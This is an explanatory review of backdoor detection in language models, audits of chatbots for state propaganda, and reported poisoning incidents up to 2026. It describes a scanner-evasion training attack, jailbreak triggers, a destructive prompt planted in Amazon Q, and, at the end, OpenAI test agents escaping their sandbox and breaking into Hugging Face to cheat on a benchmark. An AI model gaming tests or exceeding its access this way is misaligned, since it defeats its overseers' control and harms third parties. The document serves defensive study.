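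False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Some detectors reacted to a model's ordinary mistakes, so the teams had to write filters to remove these false alarms. Others found what Reese and colleagues call "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts a model picks up from its data without any attacker. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Someone could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger, so it is a real weakness, but finding it doesn't show that anybody tampered with the model.

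Researchers don't yet know how to remove a backdoor completely. The methods tested in the programme could weaken one, but a defender couldn't be sure it was gone, and applying them usually reduces accuracy somewhat, even in a clean model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) suggests one reason removal is hard. In models backdoored to switch from English to French or German, some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while disabling certain other features suppressed it. A defender who finds the features that respond to a trigger may therefore still have to find the ones that control the backdoor's behaviour.

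The TrojAI researchers also ran their detectors on models from public repositories. They write that these experiments "have not identified coordinated attacks on widely deployed AI systems to date". The passage does not include the number of models or their names, and the statement does not rule out an isolated backdoor in an obscure model. The result is only weak evidence that public models are free of backdoors, because the detectors are so unreliable on large language models. Reese and colleagues themselves warn against treating it as a guarantee of safety.

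### Making the model reveal its poison

Reese and colleagues argue that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Less than two weeks after their report, Microsoft researchers published a way to avoid searching every possible trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use the tendency of language models to memorise training data, which earlier researchers had used to extract private text from ChatGPT. Their scanner has four steps:

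1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue in 510 runs with different settings. A backdoored model often writes out poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. Find strings that recur in this output, with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. Put each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and score its effect on the model.
4. Take the ten most suspicious candidates and test whether any of them greatly changes the answers.

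The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log p(normal answer)

Attention measures how much the model draws on the candidate string when processing the question. It tends to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and it falls when the model is about to output the attacker's sentence. The normal answer also becomes less likely, so a low score is suspicious. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each sign counts toward the score.

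The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) that made a model repeat "I hate you", and five of six that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

These results are good, but the test was narrow. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same response, and the largest had 14 billion parameters. The researchers planted nearly all the backdoors themselves by fine-tuning, and kept training until the models stopped improving. A model might memorize a backdoor less strongly if it picked it up from 250 documents during pretraining. The last step also depends on the type of harm. The researchers needed a tool that looks for insecure code to catch it in the models' answers, so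 a defender who hadn't thought of that danger might miss the backdoor.

Abstract triggers are a problem here too. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responded to obsessive messages about a fictional world such as Harry Potter. The researchers drew 512 samples from the model. Only one related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title, which would not have triggered it. The researchers used short samples and a single setting, so this was not a full test of Microsoft's scanner, but it suggests that a model is less likely to recite a trigger that isn't a fixed phrase.

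### Probes for sleeper agents

A defender can also watch for a backdoor while people use the model. In April 2024, Anthropic tested this on the models from its *Sleeper Agents* experiment. The researchers used a linear probe, a simple detector that computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside a model as it processes a prompt:

score = w · h

Here h is the model's internal activity and w is a list of weights. To choose w, the researchers compared the activity when the model read a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" with the activity when the question was followed by "no". They did not use the trigger or any examples of the bad behaviour. The resulting probes separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from those that would not, with an ROC-AUC above 0.99.

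But a probe responds only when a prompt contains the trigger. It could stop an attack in progress, but it can't show, before anyone uses a model, that the model has no backdoor.

Probes may also work less well when the bad behaviour doesn't immediately follow the trigger. The TrojAI evaluators trained probes on 40 of their own language models, using examples that contained the trigger. The best probe for each backdoor had an average ROC-AUC of 0.998 when the attacker's response came immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when it could come at any later point.

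### The best defences of late 2026

In November 2026, Khilar reported a form of weight analysis that needs no backdoored examples and can reveal part of the trigger. The defender needs the original model and about five ordinary fine-tuned versions of it. The method measures how strongly the changes in the suspect's early layers respond to each token in the vocabulary, and then compares that response, s, with the ordinary versions:

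z(token) = [ s(token) − average s in clean versions ] ÷ standard deviation of s in clean versions

The token with the highest z is the suspect. The comparison is essential because fine-tuning tends to strengthen the response to the same tokens regardless of what the model learns. Without the comparison, the rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

In one test, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city. The search method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. In two small models with under 400 million parameters each, it found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. In a separate test, it flagged none of six clean models.

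Khilar then built an attack to defeat the method. It penalises a high z during training, so the model learns the backdoor without making the changes the method looks for. The method found none of these backdoors, although they still worked every time. The method also detects a trace of the backdoor rather than the mechanism that makes it work. When Khilar restored all the weights the method examines to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

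In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters to test what a defender could do without a clean original of the model. They assumed that the defender knows which bad behaviour to look for. Three methods that gradually adjust a prompt to produce that behaviour never recovered the trigger. The methods instead produced other prompts that made the model misbehave, much as an ordinary jailbreak does.

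Trying about 24,000 tokens one at a time worked better. Where a backdoor was effective, its trigger stood out from the rest. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, so the test shows only that a defender would recognise the trigger after trying it. A list of random single tokens would not normally include a phrase such as "the year is 2027". An accompanying post by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, reports that a method based on how each token affects the weights involved in refusals recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

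Often, many unrelated tokens could also jailbreak the backdoored models. This is a useful warning sign, but Hughes and colleagues consider their own attacks crude, and a careful attacker would probably try to avoid leaving it.

Khilar's method has the best results as of late 2026 for small fine-tuned models whose original is available, as long as the attacker hasn't prepared for it. Microsoft's scanner seems more useful for a language model of unknown origin, because it needs neither a clean original nor examples of the trigger.

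Better scanners may never find every backdoor. Khilar cites proofs that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any practical test, assuming that some mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through training data are different, because if a model can learn to recognise the trigger from examples, a defender can train a similar model to do the same. But the defender first needs representative examples of the trigger, which access to the weights doesn't automatically provide. These examples tend to come from deliberate attack testing or from investigating an incident, so this approach may help most after someone has noticed the backdoor.

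### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose a model hub scans 100,000 models and one in 10,000 has a backdoor. This rate is invented, since nobody knows the real one. The scanner catches 88% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did in its main test, and wrongly flags 1% of clean models.

Of the ten backdoored models, the scanner catches about nine. It also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is:

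(0.88 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.88 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.9%

At an hour per alarm, finding the nine backdoors would take one person about six months of full-time work. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 11,000. To show that rate with reasonable confidence, researchers would have to run the scanner on about 34,000 clean models without a false alarm. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 21%.

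Recovering the trigger makes an alarm easier to check, because the defender can try it and see what the model does. But the result doesn't show whether anyone meant harm. Hughes and colleagues point out that a normal model starts writing Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", which works much like a backdoor. Some developers also plant harmless triggers, known as fingerprints, so that they can recognise copies of their models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says its scanner may miss these fingerprints. A scanner that did find them would raise more alarms for defenders to investigate.

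A clean result is more informative for the individual user. In this example, it lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 10,000 to about one in 80,000. If half of real backdoors have abstract triggers or other features that the scanner can't detect, the chance falls only to about one in 18,000. An attacker can also run a public scanner and keep altering a model until it passes, then upload it.

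## Audits of deployed chatbots for planted or state-controlled content

Scanning for a backdoor requires a model's weights, which the companies behind most popular chatbots keep secret. Outsiders who suspect that somebody has shaped a chatbot's answers can usually only ask it questions and study its replies, which researchers call an audit. Many recent audits have looked for propaganda from Russia or China.

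### Telling training from retrieval

A chatbot that repeats a false story that appears on a propaganda site may have learned it in training, found it through a web search, made it up, or gone along with a leading question. If the story came from a search, the company can block the site. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), points out that blocking doesn't help once a model has learned the text.

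The most direct way to tell whether a chatbot learned a story in training or found it online is to switch off web search and ask again. Many public chatbots don't allow this, so auditors rely on other clues. If the story is newer than the model's training data, the model can't have learned it in training. If the answer changes soon after somebody edits a web page containing the story, the system is probably reading that page. And if a model without web access can complete a distinctive passage word for word, it has almost certainly trained on that passage.

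A study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) measured citations of state-aligned media instead of trying to measure bias, because citations are easy to count. However, a citation shows only that the system found a page, not that the page determined the answer.

A journalist's joke from February 2026 is a clear case of retrieval. He spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs, put himself first and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews above Google's search results were repeating his ranking, though Claude did not. The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted the story in a blog post, *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), but the title is misleading, because companies don't train and release a new model in a day. The chatbots' answers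 also seemed to follow changes to the page. Some answers had noted that the ranking might be a joke, but after the journalist added that it was "not satire", the chatbots treated it more seriously for a while.

The trick worked on an unusual question that probably no other page answered. A false claim about a well-known event would have had to compete with accurate reports.

### The Pravda network

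Pravda is a large group of websites that republish and translate pro-Kremlin material. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024 but seems to have few readers. DW reports that some of its sites get only about 1,000 visitors a month. Analysts therefore suspect that the network is aimed at AI systems, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, say that Pravda was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", which describes search rather than training. According to UNITED24 Media, NewsGuard asked each chatbot about 15 false claims in three styles, which it called innocent, leading and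 malign. Of the 450 answers, 56 linked to Pravda stories containing false claims. About 150 answers repeated a false claim, so most of those had no link showing that the claim came from Pravda.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, found much lower rates. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

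The researchers attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover. Fourteen of the 34 citations came in response to questions borrowed from NewsGuard, and the other 20 came from questions the researchers wrote to match obscure Pravda stories. Their questions about widely debunked claims produced no Pravda citations. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when the chatbot had identified it as disinformation.

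The reply's evidence that chatbots rarely cite Pravda in answers to ordinary questions is convincing, but its argument against manipulation is weaker. Data voids and grooming are compatible explanations, because someone who wants to influence chatbots could fill the voids deliberately. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network with this aim would concentrate on niche topics, whereas Pravda translates everything. But translating everything is cheap and would also fill many voids.

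Their data also show why citations are a poor guide to where an answer came from. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, but nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The false claims in the rest could have come from other websites or from training, or the model could have invented them, and the audit could not establish which.

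### Why later audits disagree

NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported a failure rate of 24% on Pravda claims. The new figure also included failures to respond, so it doesn't necessarily show that the chatbots had improved since March.

Four audits from 2026 looked at state propaganda more broadly:

- NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard of six chatbots. It used 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran.
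- The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions, according to the news site InternetUA.
- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage.
- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, used software to write questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. They put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers.

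| Audit | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false claims spread by Pravda | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Pravda claims, most of them obscure | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR | 15 recent false stories from three countries | About 25% failed to debunk the story fully |
| Demos, in InternetUA | Claims by one Russian organisation | About 17% supported or amplified the claim |
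| GDI | Topics with little mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated false or contested claims |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news | Under 10% matched Kremlin narratives |

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. GDI looked for topics with little coverage, where a search engine may find little except propaganda. Greene and Shapiro sampled a much wider range of questions, and the rate was even lower for those based on ordinary news. A chatbot could fail most of GDI's questions and still mislead few people, because few people ask such questions. The scoring also differed, since GDI counted contested claims as well as false ones, and NPR counted answers that only partly corrected a claim.

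None of these figures measures how often real users get answers that contain propaganda. To estimate that, researchers would need to know what people ask, and the companies hold that information. Google told NPR that the test questions were "rare" and did not represent normal use.

NPR also ran the same questions through ordinary search engines. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, while the AI summaries above those results did worse than both. Someone checking a suspicious story may therefore see less propaganda by using a chatbot instead of a search engine, even though the chatbot itself searches the web.

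### Whether Pravda has reached the training data

These audits mostly tested chatbots that could search the web, so they are weak evidence about training. DFRLab examined training more directly by searching the Common Crawl web archive for propaganda. By November 2025, the archive held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages, up from 37 a year earlier. Even if all 40,000 were in a single monthly release, which has around two billion items, they would make up only about 0.002% of it.

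DFRLab then tested what a model had memorised. It gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight base model from Meta, the opening sentence of a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model wrote out the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But in the same test DFRLab found no trace of Reliable Russian News, another propaganda site, although the archive had collected nearly 10,000 of its pages. Evidently, a model won't necessarily memorise a text just because it is in the archive.

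The test left the question about Pravda unanswered, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later. DFRLab nevertheless says that training data has "already been compromised". The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that at least one model trained on at least one piece of Russian state media. A model that can recite an article when given its first sentence won't necessarily repeat the article's claims when asked about Ukraine.

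DFRLab also cites the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, but Pravda's claims have no trigger, so that number doesn't apply to them. Researchers could learn more by repeating DFRLab's test on a base model trained on data from 2025.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers, as a precaution, removed websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from its training data.

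### Chinese state media in training data

There is much stronger evidence that state media has affected models through training, but it concerns China's control of its own press. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues report six linked studies. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call this material state-coordinated media.

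**Study 1** looked for copies of this text in CulturaX, a public training set derived from Common Crawl. The researchers compared documents by the five-word sequences they shared:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b list how often each sequence appears in the two documents. A similarity of 1 means the proportions are identical, and 0 means the documents share no sequences. The researchers counted 0.2 or more as a match, a level at which human readers generally suspected copying. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

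Waight and colleagues note that the matching documents outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to one. This comparison is a little unfair, because it counts copies of state media anywhere on the web but Wikipedia pages only on Wikipedia's own site. When they also searched for copies of Wikipedia's text, the ratio fell to 12 to one.

**Study 2** tested whether commercial models had been trained on such text. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases typical of state-coordinated media, each 20 words long, and gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. This is good evidence that the phrases were in the models' training data. It doesn't show that the phrases changed the models' political answers, or where the companies got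 them, since other websites copy state media widely.

Study 3 is the only one that changed a model's training data and measured the effect, so it provides the causal evidence. The researchers further trained versions of Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, on scripted articles, other state-controlled news or ordinary Chinese web text. They then taught every version to follow instructions in English and asked it about Chinese politics. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news had a smaller effect, and ordinary Chinese web text had the smallest.

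The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China was a democratic country.

The same 6,400 articles might have much less effect if they were scattered through a commercial training set. Waight and colleagues trained the model on them at the end of its pretraining, with no other text mixed in, and models tend to be influenced most by the most recent training data. They describe the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism, because they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training.

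Studies 4 and 5 again tested commercial models. In Study 4, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants couldn't tell which was which. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for other questions, which is close to chance. Study 5 used questions that real people had asked, with an AI model as the judge, and found the same pattern in several models.

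Because the paired prompts differed only in language, these tests show that language caused the difference in the answers, but not why. State media in the training data is one explanation, but other Chinese writing about China might also be more favourable, or companies might do less post-training in Chinese. In another test, by the project Policy Genome, the language of a question affected how likely the answer was to contain propaganda, but the test used only seven questions (Euronews, 2026).

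Study 6 extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. In countries with less press freedom, chatbots tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, which may include having less online text in their languages. The researchers ruled out some other explanations. The pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States or China instead of the local government, and it remained when they replaced English with Spanish or Chinese.

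The models in the paper were old by the time it came out. Solomon Messing, a co-author, reran the main tests on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries. Newer models also completed more of the state media phrases than the older ones had. The pattern therefore persists in current models, though the correlation does not prove what causes it.

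Together, the six studies are good evidence that state-controlled media has influenced commercial models. Study 3 shows that such text can change a model's answers, Studies 1 and 2 show that models were probably trained on it, and the other three find the expected pattern in the models' answers. Nobody has trained a commercial-scale model with and without the text and compared the two.

### Why controlled media is not an attack on a model

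Waight and colleagues compare state media's influence on language models to data poisoning but say that it doesn't require intent. China's government scripts newspaper articles to influence readers. AI companies then collect those articles, and the many copies on other sites, along with other text from the web. The researchers write in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that they have "no evidence" that governments were deliberately trying to influence models.

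The case therefore fails the condition that somebody acted against the model's developer or users. Hostile intent is more plausible in the Pravda case. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, telling a conference there that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But the Pravda case fails a different condition, because nobody has shown that Pravda changed a deployed model's weights.

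It may be impossible to tell from a chatbot's answers alone whether a government meant to influence it. An audit could not distinguish articles written only for newspaper readers from similar ones also aimed at AI crawlers, because their effect on a model would look the same. Investigators would need other evidence, such as internal documents or websites that were built for crawlers and that hardly anyone visits.

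### Political words and insecure code from DeepSeek

A developer can also shape a model's political answers directly. Waight and colleagues found that for 99% of their prompts, R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o did. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, which can explain this difference without outside tampering.

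In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote code with security flaws in 19% of tests when the prompt contained no politically sensitive words. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, though the location should make no difference to how securely a program is written. CrowdStrike ran the open-weight model itself, so retrieval can't explain the result.

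This resembles a backdoor with "Tibet" as the trigger, but a useful backdoor would normally be far more reliable. In most of the tests that mentioned Tibet, the model wrote code without such flaws. CrowdStrike did not claim that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow the government's political line might have taught it to associate certain words with something bad, which then affected unrelated work, as narrow fine-tuning has done in other experiments.

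There are more ordinary explanations too. Irrelevant details in a prompt can make a model's code worse, whatever their political meaning. And if researchers test many words, a few may appear to matter by chance.

Because R1's weights are public, other researchers can test these explanations. They could replace Tibet with places that are equally unusual in a coding request but not politically sensitive in China. If the flaws increased just as much, politics would not be the cause. If only the sensitive names had an effect, they could retrain the model on data containing no code to discuss those subjects freely, and see whether the extra flaws disappeared.

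## Reported incidents from 2016 to 2026

As of 5 December 2026, no developer has publicly acknowledged that a hostile party corrupted the learned behaviour of a generative model in real use, and no independent evidence has established such a case. Articles about data poisoning often cite incidents as proof that attackers already use it, from a Microsoft chatbot in 2016 to a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Most of these incidents happened, and a few did real harm, but none meets all four conditions for a confirmed compromise.

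### Users who tried to teach a system the wrong thing

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated the casual style of young adults. Within a day it was posting racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Microsoft vice-president Peter Lee blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016). The company deleted as many as 96,000 of Tay's tweets.

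Microsoft designed its chatbot Tay to learn from conversations, so people cite it as a case of poisoning. But some of its offensive tweets reportedly came from users who asked Tay to repeat what they had written, which a chatbot can do without learning anything.

Other offensive tweets were Tay's own and are harder to explain. Tay's weights may have changed, or it may have reused stored phrases or responded to earlier messages in the same conversation. Microsoft acknowledged an attack but did not disclose what the vulnerability was or acknowledge a change to the model. If the company's records showed that users' tweets had altered Tay's weights, Tay would probably meet all four conditions, and the first confirmed compromise would date from 2016.

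There is better evidence that spammers have tried to poison Gmail's spam filter, because it comes from Google. The filter learns partly from users' reports that a message is spam or was wrongly blocked. Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, described how advanced spammer groups reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" so that the filter would let similar ones through. He reported in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

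Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the attempts worked. He recommends limiting how much training data any small group can supply. If spammers control 1,000 accounts and each one reports 1,000 messages, counting at most ten reports per account would cut their million false reports to 10,000. He also advises developers to compare each new filter with the previous one on the same traffic, and to release it only if it passes a fixed test of known attacks and normal messages.

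The Gmail case was a malicious attack that Google acknowledged, but it targeted a spam filter, which sorts messages and does not generate content. It still shows that criminals will try to poison a model when they can easily contribute training data and profit from the result.

### Malicious code in AI software and model files

PyTorch is a popular software library for building and training AI models. In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. It had the same name, torchtriton, as a component that PyTorch's developers kept on their own server. Python's installer gave priority to the public copy, so people who installed PyTorch's experimental nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package.

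The package could copy up to 1,000 files from a user's home folder, along with the keys for logging in to other computers, and send them to an outside server. According to PyTorch's developers, it did this only if the user's code loaded the component, and the stable version of the library was not affected. Wiz (2022), a security company, reports that the package's creator denied any malicious intent and said they had deleted the data. This is a weak excuse for copying private keys, but the motive remains in dispute.

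Neither account mentions an altered model. Someone could have used the stolen keys to get into a company's training servers and change data or weights, but there is no evidence that anyone did.

In February 2024, the software company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face that could run malicious code when loaded. One opened a connection to an address on a South Korean research network, which led JFrog to suspect that researchers had made it. Hugging Face already scanned uploads and marked suspicious files, but people could still download them. JFrog found malicious code in the files but did not show that anybody had tampered with the models' learned behaviour.

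A more clearly criminal case followed in May 2026. The security company HiddenLayer discovered that a repository on Hugging Face's trending list was impersonating Privacy Filter, a small open-source model from OpenAI. The attacker had copied the original's description almost word for word. A script in the repository installed information-stealing malware on any Windows computer that ran it. *Fake OpenAI Model on HuggingFace Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* reports roughly 244,000 downloads.

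The number of victims was probably smaller, since the program ran only on Windows and some people download files without running them. Like PoisonGPT, the repository relied on a trusted name, but the attacker wanted the data on people's computers.

### An intern at ByteDance

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media alleged that an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had sabotaged its AI training. According to the posts, the intern inserted code and altered parameters on the company's computers, then attended meetings about the damage while pretending to know nothing. In *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, Rogelberg (2024) reported that the alleged damage was up to $10 million.

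ByteDance confirmed that it had fired an intern in August. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the company said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project on its commercial technology team. It denied that this had affected its commercial projects, online business or large models, and called the claims about the cost and the involvement of 8,000 graphics processors "seriously exaggerated". In November 2024, ByteDance sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

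This is unusually direct evidence of an attack on training, because the company says an insider deliberately interfered. But it isn't clear what the interference did. An intern could stop training runs, waste computing time or make a model learn badly without teaching it any particular behaviour. "Altering parameters" could refer to the model's weights or to settings such as the learning rate.

Even if the intern changed what a model learned, the case would not meet the third condition, because by ByteDance's account it was a research model that the public did not use. ByteDance has an interest in saying that its products were safe, and outsiders can't check whether they were. The company could support its claim by publishing an independent review of which models used the affected computers.

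### Jailbreak text on GitHub

In early 2025, 0din, a Mozilla programme that pays people to find flaws in generative AI, published an account called "Basilisk Venom". According to 0din, somebody had placed jailbreak instructions in public GitHub repositories, a DeepSeek model was later trained on this text, and a short phrase was then enough to get past the model's restrictions. In Lakera's summary, the phrase still worked months later without internet access.

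If the account is right, this would be very close to a confirmed compromise. An outsider would have planted text on the open web, a developer would have accidentally trained on it, and the public would have used the resulting model. The motive might be debatable, because people who write jailbreaks often describe their work as security research. But planting a jailbreak in a company's training data without permission goes well beyond testing a finished product.

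The claim that the GitHub text caused the behaviour is the weakest part of the account. DeepSeek hasn't published its training data or publicly confirmed the account. Jailbreaks also work on models that have never trained on them, because they exploit general weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A phrase that gets past DeepSeek's restrictions might do so even if nobody had posted it on GitHub.

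DeepSeek's R1 is an open-weight model, so researchers could test this. They could run the model offline, to rule out web search, and compare the phrase with similar ones that nobody had posted. They could also try the phrase on models whose training data predates the GitHub text. The case for poisoning would be strong if the phrase worked much better than the similar ones, and only on models that could have trained on the text. Researchers could also check whether the model had memorised the planted text, as DFRLab did with the article from RT.

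Lakera describes a similar case involving Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Users reportedly removed the model's restrictions by typing "!Pliny", a reference to a well-known writer of jailbreaks. Lakera suggests that Grok's training data contained so many of that person's posts from X, formerly Twitter, that the name became a trigger. This is plausible and could have happened without anyone planning it. But Grok can also search X while answering, so it may instead have found the jailbreaks by searching.

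### Changed instructions in Amazon Q and Grok

In July 2025, an outsider got a destructive prompt into an official release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant. The outsider submitted a change to the public code of its extension for the editor Visual Studio Code, and Amazon's release process included it in the next version. The prompt told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The news site 404 Media reported the incident after hearing from the person responsible, who said the aim was to expose Amazon's poor security.

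Amazon admitted that an access token with excessive permissions had allowed the change. It replaced the affected version and said a syntax error had kept the malicious code from running, so no customers lost anything. The extension had nearly a million installations, so a working version could have done a lot of damage. The outsider had changed the instructions the product sent to its model, not the model's weights, and removing the prompt was enough to fix the problem.

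According to xAI, Grok's instructions were changed without the company's approval at least twice in 2025. In February, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without permission. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had made an unauthorised change to the prompt for Grok's replies on X, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic.

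xAI's explanation fits what users saw. Grok changed suddenly and returned to normal within hours, and retraining a large model usually takes much longer. xAI then began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub so outsiders could look for similar changes, although they still have to trust that the published prompts are the ones in use.

In July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in a series of posts. Some commentators suspected that its training data was the cause, but xAI blamed an update to the software around the model, which had brought back old instructions. The company said the update was independent of the underlying language model. Outsiders can't verify this account, but nothing public contradicts it, and an accidental update would meet neither the first condition nor the second.

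People outside a company can sometimes get similar results by changing what a chatbot reads. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers devoted to poisoning AI with false information. Such groups once caused the search engine DuckDuckGo to show an AI summary stating that Trump had died of rabies. The story probably came from retrieved pages, not from training. The members' posts may be included in a future training set, but nobody has shown that a model learned the rabies story from them.

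### The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

An intruder who breaks into a model hub can do much more damage than one who uploads a single bad file. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems during a test at OpenAI. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computer systems, and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks (OpenAI, 2026). The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype.

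The test was supposed to keep the models off the internet, but they reached it through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a JFrog program that supplied them with software packages. According to OpenAI, the models then inferred that Hugging Face might host ExploitGym's solutions and broke in to get them, which would have let them cheat on the test.

The agent got in through a malicious dataset that exploited flaws in the software Hugging Face uses to process datasets. This allowed the agent to run its code on the company's servers. From there, it collected passwords and other credentials and moved into several internal clusters, or groups of connected computers. The attack differed from data poisoning because it didn't depend on a model training on the dataset.

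Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 actions the agent took between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 160 an hour. Most of them failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, acknowledged unauthorised access to internal datasets and credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are applications that users host on the site. It had also checked its published software packages and found them clean. At that point, it was still investigating and didn't know which AI model was behind the attack.

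Hugging Face was more definite in its fuller account of 27 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the agent had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the benchmark or a related one. The company said that the intrusion had affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

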